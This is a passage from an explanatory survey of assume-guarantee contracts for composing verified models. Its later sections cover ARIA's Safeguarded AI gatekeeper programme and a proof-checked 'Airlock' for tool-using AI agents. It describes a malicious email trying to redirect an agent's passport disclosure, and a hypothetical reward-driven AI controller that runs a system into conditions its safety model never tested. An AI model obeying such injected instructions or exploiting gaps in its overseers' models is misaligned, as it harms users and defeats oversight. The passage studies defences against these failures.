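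The user layer checks a plan against one person's instructions. It doesn't cover messages from other agents, which can mislead an agent even if no single message is malicious. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person.

### Contracts without probabilities

Other researchers use contracts with exact verdicts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an agent one contract that covers its whole sequence of tool calls. For example, the contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. While the agent works, a monitor tracks whether the assumption has permanently failed, the guarantee has been permanently broken, or the outcome is still undecided. This method needs no distribution of inputs, but it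 covers only what can be observed in the tool calls and doesn't estimate in advance how often the agent will fail.

*CONTINUITY* (2026) gives conditions under which a chain of security checks composes. An earlier check or an authenticated starting point must establish every guarantee that a later check needs. An agent can gain authority only through a separate grant, and data from an untrusted source normally stays marked as untrusted. A permit must also name the exact action, including the tool, the recipient and the parameters, so a permit to refund one customer doesn't authorize a refund to another.

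A program can check conditions like these exactly, so they don't use up any of the allowed failure probability. In the care robot, these checks could ensure that the operational layer receives the plan the user layer approved, which the three-layer bound assumes. They can't establish that the approved plan is what the caregiver meant, so that part of the guarantee would still need a measured probability.

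## Coupled dynamical models and when stability survives composition

The care robot's layers check a plan one after another, so each layer relies mostly on the one before it, but the parts of a physical model usually affect each other all the time. When one generator in an electricity grid slows down, the others respond, and their response acts back on the first. Parts that would each settle alone may therefore never settle once connected. Capucci and Myers (2026) propose contracts for such models in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, first for machines that move in steps and then for differential equations.

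### Certified Moore machines

A *Moore machine* has a state, an update that computes the next state from the current state and an input, and an output that depends only on the current state. One example is a water tank, observed once an hour, that delivers 10% of its water to customers every hour and pumps another 10% into a second tank. Its state is the amount of water x, its input is the inflow a, and its output is the flow 0.1x to the second tank. The update changes x to 0.8x + a.

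A contract for a Moore machine consists of an assumption about inputs and a guarantee about outputs, and its proof needs a set of safe states. Capucci and Myers call the machine certified if two implications hold:

1. If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
2. If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

Suppose the tank is safe when it holds at most 1,000 litres. Its assumption is that at most 200 litres flow in each hour, and its guarantee is that it pumps at most 100 litres an hour into the other tank. Both implications hold, since 0.8 × 1,000 + 200 = 1,000 and a tenth of 1,000 is 100.

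Now let the second tank be identical, pump into the first, and let both also receive water from outside. The *wiring* determines where each machine's input comes from and which outputs are visible outside. It has to meet two conditions of its own:

1. The parts' guarantees and the assumption about the outside together imply every part's assumption.
2. The parts' guarantees together imply the guarantee of the whole.

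If each tank gets at most 100 litres an hour from outside, the first condition holds, because 100 from outside and 100 from the other tank make 200. Under the composition rule, certified machines connected by a wiring that meets these conditions form a certified machine. Its safe states are those in which every part is safe. The proof follows one step of the system. If every part is in a safe state, every output meets its guarantee. By the first condition, every input then meets its assumption, so every part moves to a safe state.

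Each tank's proof relies on the other tank's guarantee, so the reasoning is circular. It is sound because a Moore machine's current output doesn't depend on its current input. The one-step delays in McMillan's rule for liveness serve the same purpose. The two copying programs are also an example of this reasoning if they take their steps together and 0 is each program's only safe state, allowed input and promised output.

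Capucci and Myers state all this in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose. They treat machines and wirings as the same kind of object, a *lens*, which is a pair of functions, one carrying outputs outwards and the other carrying inputs inwards. The composition rule then follows because connecting two certified lenses gives a certified lens. An engineer can therefore check a wiring once and use it inside a larger one. The theory also covers machines whose update returns a set of possible next states, a probability distribution over them, or a rate of change.

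### From a coarse model to a finer one

Another rule transfers a certificate from a simple model to a detailed one. It requires a map from the detailed model's states to the simple model's states. Updating the detailed model one step and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map first and then updating the simple model. The inputs and outputs must match in the same way. If the simple model is certified, so is the detailed one, and the detailed model's safe states are those that map to safe states of the simple model.

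For the two tanks, a simple model might track only the total amount of water. Pumping between the tanks doesn't change the total, and customers take 10% of it every hour, so the next total is 0.9 times the current one plus the inflow from outside. If that inflow is at most 200 litres an hour, the total never exceeds 2,000 litres if it starts at or below that amount. By the transfer rule, the same limit holds in the two-tank model without a separate check. This doesn't guarantee that each tank stays below 1,000 litres, because the simple model doesn't track how the water is divided.

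The rule as Capucci and Myers state it requires the updates to match exactly, but scientists who simplify a physical model usually accept small errors.

### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, written x′, instead of its next value. The equation x′ = −x + a makes x shrink at a rate proportional to its size, while the input a pushes it up or down. Without input, x returns to 0, the equation's *equilibrium*, meaning the value at which x stays constant.

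The relevant property for connected parts is *input-to-state stability*, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A system has it if, for every starting point and every input,

|x(t)| ≤ κ₁(κ₂(|x(0)|) · e⁻ᵗ) + κ₃(‖a‖).

Here ‖a‖ is the largest size the input reaches, and κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ are functions that start at 0 and increase without limit. The first term is the effect of the starting point, which fades over time. The second is the lasting effect of the input, which is small if the input is small. For x′ = −x + a, all three functions can be the identity. If x starts at 10 and the input never exceeds 1, then after five units of time x is at most 10 × e⁻⁵ + 1, or about 1.07. A local version covers systems that behave this way only near the equilibrium.

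To check the definition directly, one would have to solve the equation, which is often impossible. A *Lyapunov function* makes this unnecessary. It is a function φ of the state that is 0 at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, somewhat like the energy of a pendulum. Its rate of change has to satisfy

φ′ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ),

where α measures the size of the input and κ increases from 0. When φ is large compared with the input, it has to fall. A theorem by Sontag and others states that a local function of this kind exists exactly when the equilibrium is locally input-to-state stable. For the global property, it is enough that φ and κ also grow without limit.

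For x′ = −x + a, the function x² lets us bound the effect of the input a on x without solving the equation. The rate of change of x² is 2x · x′ = −2x² + 2xa. Since 2xa is never more than x² + a², the rate is at most −x² + a². In the contract, the assumption is stated in terms of a², and the guarantee is that x² bounds what the other parts receive from x.

### What the wiring uses up

Now connect two such parts, so that each pushes on the other with strength k:

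```
x' = -x + k*y
y' = -y + k*x
```

Each part satisfies its contract for every k, however large, because k appears only in the wiring. Substituting ky and kx for the two inputs gives:

1. The rate of x² is at most −x² + k²y².
2. The rate of y² is at most −y² + k²x².
3. Adding these, the rate of x² + y² is at most −(1 − k²)(x² + y²).

The sum is a Lyapunov function for the connected system only if 1 − k² is positive, which for positive k means k < 1. Each part on its own has a decay equal to its whole certificate, and the wiring uses up a fraction k² of that decay. Capucci and Myers call the amount used up the *slack* and add up the slacks of all the parts and wirings. The connected system is stable if the certificate exceeds the total slack by an amount that itself grows without limit.

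In this example, the sum x + y changes at a rate of (−1 + k) times itself, and the difference x − y at a rate of (−1 − k) times itself. The factors −1 + k and −1 − k are the system's eigenvalues, so the system is stable exactly when both are negative.

| k | Share of the decay used up | Eigenvalues | If x and y both start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | −0.5 and −1.5 | both shrink towards 0 |
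| 1 | 100% | 0 and −2 | both stay at 1 |
| 2 | 400% | 1 and −3 | both grow without limit |

At k = 2, if x and y both start at 0.001, they reach about 22 after ten units of time, although each part alone would return to 0. At k = 0.5, the certificate shows that x² + y² shrinks at a rate of at least 0.75 times its size, while the slowest actual rate is 1 times its size. Eigenvalues determine whether a system of two linear equations is stable. Nonlinear equations have no such general test, but Lyapunov functions work for them too.

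Here the contracts give the exact limit on k, but in other cases they are too cautious. Suppose x affects y with the opposite sign, so that x′ = −x + 2y and y′ = −y − 2x. The two influences then cancel in the rate of x² + y², which is −2(x² + y²), so the system is stable. But the contracts measure an input by its square, which doesn't depend on its sign, so the wiring still appears to use up 400% of the decay.

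The result also depends on how the certificates are scaled. Take x′ = −x + 4y and y′ = −y + 0.1x. With x² and y², the coupling term is 16 times the decay of y², and the proof fails. With x² and 40y², the coupling cancels only 40% of the decay of each part. Suitable weights exist for two parts of this kind whenever the product of the two coupling strengths is below 1, and here it is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Choosing the weight 40 requires knowing both parts, so the teams that write the two certificates have to agree on the weights, or someone has to rescale the certificates when the parts are combined.

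In a chain, where x affects y but y doesn't affect x, rescaling always works. If y′ = −y + 2x, the certificates 8x² and y² are enough, because the wiring then uses up half the decay of the first. Capucci and Myers show in their own example how stable systems compose in sequence if there is enough slack. (Their text swaps the assumptions of the two parts at one point, but the correct condition is that the first part's guarantee covers the second part's assumption.)

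### Small gains

Control engineers know the condition on the product as the small-gain theorem. The *gain* of a part is roughly the factor by which it can magnify its input, and a loop of two parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* connects this theorem with contracts by letting a contract contain a parameter. In the example with k = 0.5, when x and y both start between −1 and 1, each part satisfies this contract for every number p: if the other variable never exceeds p in size, its own variable never exceeds 0.5p + 1.

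Suppose we already know that y never exceeds 10. Then x never exceeds 6, so y never exceeds 4, so x never exceeds 3. Repeating the argument gives bounds that approach 2. With k = 2, the same calculation gives bounds of 21, then 43, and they keep growing.

The theorem includes the classical one as a special case and also covers properties such as recurrence. In the paper's example, the theorem certifies that two connected freeway segments have intermittent congestion. Al Khatib and Zamani use a similar condition to build controllers. They design each part's controller separately to satisfy that part's own parameterized contract, and the condition on the sequence of parameters then determines whether the connected system has a contract too.

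The calculation above started from a limit of 10 known in advance. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, point out that the freeway paper's main theorem needs such a starting point. At least one part must meet its contract for some value of the parameter whatever the others do, which breaks the circular reasoning. They wanted rules that work without this requirement, in continuous as well as discrete time.

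### Why continuous time makes circular proofs harder

The proof that the copying programs keep their variables at 0 uses the first moment when a variable is nonzero. In continuous time there may be no such moment. Saoud and colleagues show this with a part that starts at x = 0 and has the equation x′ = √w, where w is its input. Its contract assumes w is always 0 and guarantees x is always 0. The part satisfies this contract because x can't change while w is 0.

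Connecting the output to the input gives x′ = √x. One solution stays at 0 forever. Another is x = t²/4, because its rate of change is t/2, which is the square root of t²/4. This solution starts at 0 and is positive at every later time. The contract therefore holds at time 0 but has already failed at any positive time, so there is no first violation to trace to a component.

Saoud and colleagues therefore distinguish two readings of a contract, which correspond to the "as long as" and "one step longer" readings of Abadi and Lamport:

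- A part satisfies its contract *weakly* if the guarantee holds up to every time t up to which the assumption has held.
- It satisfies the contract *strongly* if the guarantee on its output also lasts a little longer than that. The extra time can be as short as one likes and can differ from moment to moment, but it can't be zero. At the start, the guarantee on the output must hold without any assumption about the other parts.

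If the connections between the parts form no loop, weak satisfaction is enough. If there are loops, at least one part in each loop has to satisfy its contract strongly, and any guarantee that has held at every moment before t must also hold at t. The proof uses the longest stretch of time on which all the guarantees hold. They also hold at the end of that stretch because of the second condition, and then slightly beyond it because of strong satisfaction. If the stretch ended before the run did, it would not be the longest, so it must cover the whole run.

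The second condition requires limits to include their boundary. Suppose a part's output equals its input, and its contract assumes that the input stays strictly between −1 and 1 and guarantees the same for the output. Because the signals are continuous, a value strictly inside the range stays inside for a little longer, so the part satisfies the contract strongly. But if its output feeds its input, any continuous signal that starts at 0 is a possible behaviour, including one that rises to 1. The guarantee holds until the signal reaches 1 and fails at that moment.

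Saoud and colleagues describe three ways to get strong satisfaction from a part that satisfies its contract only weakly:

- *Delay.* If other parts receive the output with a fixed delay, it stays correct for at least that long after the assumption fails.
- *Sampling.* If the output changes only at certain instants, it stays correct until the next one.
- *A margin.* If the guarantee is slightly stricter than the other parts need, a continuous output takes some time to cross the gap.

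Small-gain problems can provide a margin. Suppose again that k = 0.5 and both variables start between −1 and 1, and let each part assume that the other never exceeds 2.2. Each can then guarantee that it stays below 0.5 × 2.2 + 1 = 2.1, which leaves a margin of 0.1. The circular proof therefore works without a limit known in advance. It works with any positive margin, however small, so neither variable exceeds 2. If k is 1 or more, kp + 1 is always greater than p, so no assumption leaves a margin. Saoud and colleagues prove the small-gain theorem for bounded signals this way.

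The square root causes trouble because it is infinitely steep at 0. Raising the input from 0 to 0.0001 raises the rate of change by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the factor is larger still for smaller inputs. No repair is needed if the rates change at most in proportion to changes in the states and inputs, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Weak satisfaction is then enough, even in loops, for contracts that keep the variables within fixed closed ranges. For example, suppose the temperatures of two rooms each drift towards the other's. If each contract assumes that the other room stays between 0 and 25 degrees and guarantees the same for its own room, both stay in that range, even though there is no margin and the gain is exactly 1. The rooms needn't return to any particular temperature, just as x and y stayed at 1 in the table.

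A part also satisfies its contract strongly if it is robustly safe, its equations are locally Lipschitz, and its safe set includes its boundary, according to *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022). *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) extends weak and strong satisfaction to hybrid systems, which change smoothly at some times and jump at others, such as a heater with a thermostat. For these systems too, weak satisfaction is enough for chains but generally not for feedback.

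Capucci and Myers's Lyapunov contracts avoid the circularity in another way. Their inequalities concern the rate of change at a single instant, for every state and every input, so they can be added up without assuming anything about what the other parts will do later. The argument about time comes afterwards, in a single application of the Lyapunov theorem to the whole system. The equations must also be Lipschitz, which excludes x′ = √w.

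### Computing contracts that fit together

Saoud and colleagues take the parts' contracts as given and leave open how to find them. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, a later paper on which Saoud also worked, compute them for systems that move in steps. Each part starts with its own requirement over a limited number of steps, and its neighbours' influence counts as a disturbance. The *resilience* of a part is the largest disturbance under which it still meets its requirement. For two parts, the algorithm goes back and forth:

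1. Compute the first part's resilience and make it the first part's assumption.
2. Work out how far the second part may move without causing a larger disturbance, and add this limit to the second part's requirement.
3. Compute the second part's resilience under the extended requirement, and add the resulting limit to the first part's requirement.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next x is 0.5x + 0.4y and the next y is 0.5y + 0.4x, that x must stay within 10 of zero and y within 20, and that each may start anywhere in its range. When x is 10, 0.5x is 5, so the disturbance 0.4y can be at most 5 and y must stay within 12.5. With y in that smaller range, the disturbance 0.4x can be at most 6.25, which allows x to go up to about 15.6. The first part already keeps x within 10, so the algorithm stops with a pair of contracts that fit together.

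If the strength of the connection is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the limits shrink towards 0 at every round. The limit on y falls to about 8.3, then the limit on x to 6.9, then the limit on y to 5.8. The connected system is unstable, and no ranges of positive size would work. Monir and colleagues therefore prove that the contracts are correct if the algorithm terminates, but not that it always terminates. For two parts, they also prove that the assumptions are the largest possible among those that limit only the size of the disturbance. With three or more parts, someone has to choose weights that divide each part's tolerance among its neighbours, and the resulting assumptions may be stricter than necessary.

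The contracts are plain implications, which are too weak for circular proofs in general. They are enough for limits of this kind because the next state depends only on earlier inputs. If a part's assumption had held so far and the part broke its limit at the next step, the disturbances could still stay small from then on. The assumption would then hold throughout, and the part would have violated its contract.

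Their largest example is a small direct-current power grid with two sources and three loads. Every unit's voltage has to be within 45 volts of the nominal 450 at step 15. The equations are nonlinear, so an automatic solver looked for the largest tolerable disturbance by trying increasing sizes. The resulting assumptions allow a disturbance of about 25 for one load and 76 for another. In simulations from four random starting points, all the voltages ended in the required range, which supports the result but adds little to the proof. The requirement covers only step 15, and the method can't yet show that the grid stays stable indefinitely.

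### What the theory doesn't yet cover

As of April 2026, Capucci and Myers had no implementation. They say their paper is about the abstract algebra and leave practical tools to future work. An engineer using the composition rule would have to find the certificates with other software and check the wiring conditions separately.

The rules cover properties of states, such as staying in a safe set, and the stability of equilibria. Capucci and Myers want to extend them to temporal properties, such as "the battery is fully charged again and again". A known method is to run the system together with an automaton that tracks the property and look for a certificate for the pair. For random systems, the certificate can be a quantity that falls on average. Capucci and Myers believe their theory can accommodate such certificates but haven't shown it.

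When machines involve chance, composing them treats their random outcomes at a given step as independent. Suppose that a storm stops a wind farm on 1% of days and brings down a power line on the same days. If the two are modelled as separate machines, each with a 1% chance of failing, the composed model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail on the same day, but the true chance is 1 in 100. A modeller can correct this by making the storm a machine of its own, whose output both other machines take as input. The remaining random outcomes can then reasonably be treated as independent. The modeller has to do this for every cause that affects several parts, and the composition rule does not detect any that are missed.

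## The Safeguarded AI programme and the gap between model and world

One storm can stop a wind farm and bring down a power line. A modeller who leaves out the storm can still get a valid proof, but it will be about a grid in which the farm and the line fail independently. Such omissions matter for *guaranteed safe AI*, the family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, because these approaches base the safety of powerful AI systems on proofs about a model of the world.

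### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The plan adds a safety specification and a verifier to the world model. The specification defines which effects of the AI system are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model, ideally a proof that it always does or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the rest of the car, other road users, the weather and the preferences of the people involved, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules.

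Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because tests cover only the situations that testers try. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with standardised tests at level 2. They ask for at least level 8 for a strong guarantee, which means the verifier can determine how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read.

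The verifier can check each plan the AI system produces, and the neural network behind the plans can then remain a black box. A harder requirement is that the world model include every future effect that matters to the specification. No verifier can check this, because verifiers have only the model to work with.

### Why the model has to come in parts

A single model of a country's grid, weather and customers would suffer from state explosion. An engineer can judge whether a model of one transformer is right by comparing it with measurements, but nobody could do this for the whole country at once. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) wants teams of people to audit the models, which he calls the "root of trust" for certification.

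The parts need different kinds of mathematics, such as differential equations for generators, probabilities for the weather and automata for software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect people to model engineered parts more rigorously than social ones. Contracts let a team update its own submodel, for example after households install solar panels, as long as the new contract refines the old one.

But effects cross the boundaries between fields. Dalrymple's example is an epidemic lockdown, which changes the demand for electricity. Epidemiologists and grid engineers can build their submodels separately, but somebody has to know that the submodels are connected.

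### What ARIA has funded

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. His programme thesis proposed a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that keeps another AI system within agreed limits by checking its behaviour against a world model. Large AI models would help people write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify. A small verified program would check the proofs. The programme had three strands, for tools, machine learning and applications, and aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

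Part of the tools strand was a search for a common mathematical language for connecting models of different kinds. Dalrymple's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) summarises a workshop held that March on composing models, specifications and proofs. One proposal was a specification language that would include known verification techniques, such as rely-guarantee reasoning, as special cases. Capucci and Myers pursue a similar aim with their composition rule for dynamical models, which the programme's current thesis lists as further reading.

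In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications for its main funding closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading AI models had improved faster than he had expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop would arrive without ARIA's money. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA), Nora Ammann has since succeeded him as director, and he advises the programme.

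In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann puts the £18 million meant for training models into the tools instead. She writes that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now use the internet. The programme is due to end in late 2027. In May 2026 the tools were fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still available.

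Ammann expects AI systems to produce far more proofs than people could read. She writes that trust will then depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or an epidemic, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

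### Two tanks on one power supply

Suppose two teams each model a water tank that may hold at most 1,000 litres. Each tank receives at most 200 litres an hour, and a pump removes 20% of its contents every hour. A tank that holds x litres now will hold at most 0.8x + 200 in an hour, which is within the limit if x is, as with the connected tanks. No pipe connects these two tanks, so the composed model has two separate parts, and it follows immediately from the composition rule that neither tank overflows.

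Each team has also tested its own tank, and the pump always removed 20% an hour. But both pumps use the same power supply, which can run only one of them at full speed. When both run, each removes only 10%. After an hour, each full tank would have to hold 0.9 × 1,000 + 200 = 1,100 litres, so both overflow.

Every step of the proof is correct. The contracts carry it from the submodels to the composed model, but they can't show that the composed model matches the two real tanks. It can fail to do so in several ways:

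- *A submodel is wrong.* A worn pump might remove 15% instead of 20%.
- *The wiring is incomplete.* Here both submodels agreed with the tests, but the model has no connection for the shared supply.
- *The outermost assumption fails.* A storm might bring 300 litres an hour. No component can discharge the assumption about inflow, because the water comes from outside the model.

Contracts could have exposed the shared power supply if each tank's contract had assumed full power for its pump. To discharge these assumptions, the teams would have needed a submodel of the supply, which could guarantee full power for only one pump at a time, so the proof would have failed. But neither team had a reason to write that assumption, because its pump had always had full power.

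Computer memory has a similar weakness. Data in different rows of a memory chip should be independent, but on some chips a program that repeatedly reads one row can change bits in neighboring rows. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. One remedy they discuss is to extend the proofs to cover the hardware, starting with simple devices that reveal tampering.

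### What the critics say

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that the plan only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs and likes formal verification, but he thinks some of its advocates claim too much. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. The tank example supports this, since an engineer who asked what could slow both pumps at once would probably think of the power supply.

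Biology is his clearest example. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. It is much easier to prove only that a machine never makes certain known pathogens, which requires no model of the human body but doesn't protect against new ones.

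Critics also point out that engineers have proved things about the software in aircraft and spacecraft, but no aircraft comes with a proof that it won't crash. Such a proof would be worth a great deal of money, so its absence suggests that it is very hard to get.

Dalrymple and colleagues distrust tests partly because an attacker may find an input that the testers missed, but an attacker may also find an interaction that the modellers missed. The AI system could expose such an interaction without being hostile. Suppose that operators have always emptied the two tanks in turn, so the supply has never been overloaded. An AI controller that is rewarded for every litre it handles, and limited only by the proof, would keep both tanks nearly full and both pumps running, putting the system in conditions where nobody has tested the model.

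Hatfield-Dodds's objection about neural networks is easier to answer. He says even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This is a problem for proofs about the network itself, but a gatekeeper can check the network's outputs instead.

### Replies to the critics

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is true only of the beliefs that somebody writes down. Nobody wrote down that the two pumps don't affect each other. The model merely lacks a connection between them, and an auditor can easily overlook the omission.

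They also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it could, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker has to predict the results of one plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do in every situation the specification includes. The AI system's own model of the world may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

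Their more practical replies are conservative bounds, several models at once, and monitoring.

A conservative model allows more than can happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people's choices as nondeterministic, so the proof must cover every action the model allows. The tank model could likewise let the pump remove anything between 10% and 20% an hour. The level after an hour is then at most 0.9x plus the inflow, so the tank is safe if at most 100 litres flow in. This proof holds for the real tanks even though nobody modelled the power supply, but it halves the permitted inflow. If the model also lets the pumps stop for any length of time, no steady inflow is safe. Wide bounds can cover an unknown interaction if it is mild enough, but if they are too wide, no useful action can be proved safe.

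The verifier can also require the specification to hold in several models, or weight the models by how plausible they are. If one team had worked from the electrical drawings, its model would include the power supply, and the proof would fail in that model. But teams with the same documents and training tend to leave out the same things.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about a model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is 0.37. As with the care robot's steps, the limit ε must hold at each step given that the earlier steps went well. Somebody also has to estimate ε, and a thousand successful tests of each tank on its own would not detect errors that occur only when both pumps run.

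Monitoring doesn't require knowing what the model lacks. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and the car takes a backup action if they don't. Dalrymple's thesis adds a backup controller that performs less well but is provably safe in more situations. Suppose that each tank contains 500 litres, 200 litres flow in, and both pumps run. The model predicts at most 600 litres an hour later, but the sensors read 650. The monitor detects the discrepancy while each tank still has room for 350 litres, and the backup controller can close the inlets.

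For slow processes like this one, monitoring is probably the best of the three replies. It doesn't help if the first deviation already does the harm, as when an AI agent emails a secret to a stranger. It also fails if the backup depends on whatever went wrong. If the inlet valves draw power from the same overloaded supply, they may not close.

### From a record to the world

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026), Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi set out what must be true for a proof about a description to protect something in the world. They consider AI agents that act for people by calling software tools. Their contracts are machine-enforceable agreements between people, not assumption-guarantee pairs.

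In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a trip. The agreement limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels that an agreed judge has rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. The agent runs inside a closed environment called the Airlock, which refuses any tool call that the agent submits without a valid proof that the agreement will hold throughout the call. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the call fails because no valid proof exists.

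The proofs are about a record of bookings, payments and disclosures. To conclude that the family's actual money and passport are safe, Ciliberto and colleagues need seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Checker | The proof checker accepts only true statements. |
| Coverage | The model of each tool includes everything that can happen to the record while the tool runs. |
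| Control | The routine that runs between the agent's calls starts the agreement in a permitted state and keeps it in one. |
| Execution | A call runs only with an accepted proof that is still valid. |
| Fidelity | The record remains a correct description of the world. |
| Adequacy | If the record is correct and within the agreed limits, the world is safe. |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through its tools. |

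Fidelity and adequacy connect the record to the world. For the budget, the Airlock keeps the payment credentials and enters each payment instruction in a register before sending it. Fidelity here means that the real charges never exceed the registered total, which holds if the payment provider never charges more than an instruction allows. Adequacy means that the real charges then stay within €2,000, because the agreement keeps the registered total within that limit. The arithmetic is easy to prove, but someone has to supply evidence of how the provider behaves.

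Ciliberto and colleagues also build larger systems from modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings, but warn that modules with separate variables can still affect each other. Their theorem for combining modules therefore requires that, when tools run together, each module changes only in ways that its own model allows. The two tanks violate this condition because, with both pumps running, a full tank would have to go from 1,000 to 1,100 litres, which its model excludes. The modellers have to revise the models or treat the two tanks as one system. The condition identifies what went wrong, but it concerns the behaviour of real services and devices. A proof can establish it only from further assumptions about them, so the argument eventually has to rest on evidence.

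Somebody has to be responsible for whatever remains assumed. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest going through the assumptions one by one. The parties can prove an assumption from more specific ones, name someone who answers for it, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or accept the risk. For the tanks, the company that installed the power supply could commit to full power for both pumps, and a test with both running would check that commitment. The parties may also have to accept that the agreement doesn't cover everything they care about. An agreement that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates can lead to a useless trip, even if the agent obeys every clause.

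The isolation assumption makes the modelling easier because it removes interactions. The Airlock's designers don't have to predict what the agent might do to a bank account that it can reach only through a tool. The engineers could do something similar for the tanks by giving each pump its own supply, which would make the original model correct. Similar isolation kept the hackers who attacked the HACMS helicopter inside one partition of its software. This approach suits payments, documents and computer networks, where people control who can do what, but nobody can isolate the parts of an epidemic or the weather in this way. ARIA's decision to start with cybersecurity therefore seems sensible.

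Ciliberto and colleagues provide machine-checked proofs in Lean, but so far only for one agent under one agreement. They haven't yet measured how often such agreements capture what people want, or tested whether agents can find the proofs in time.
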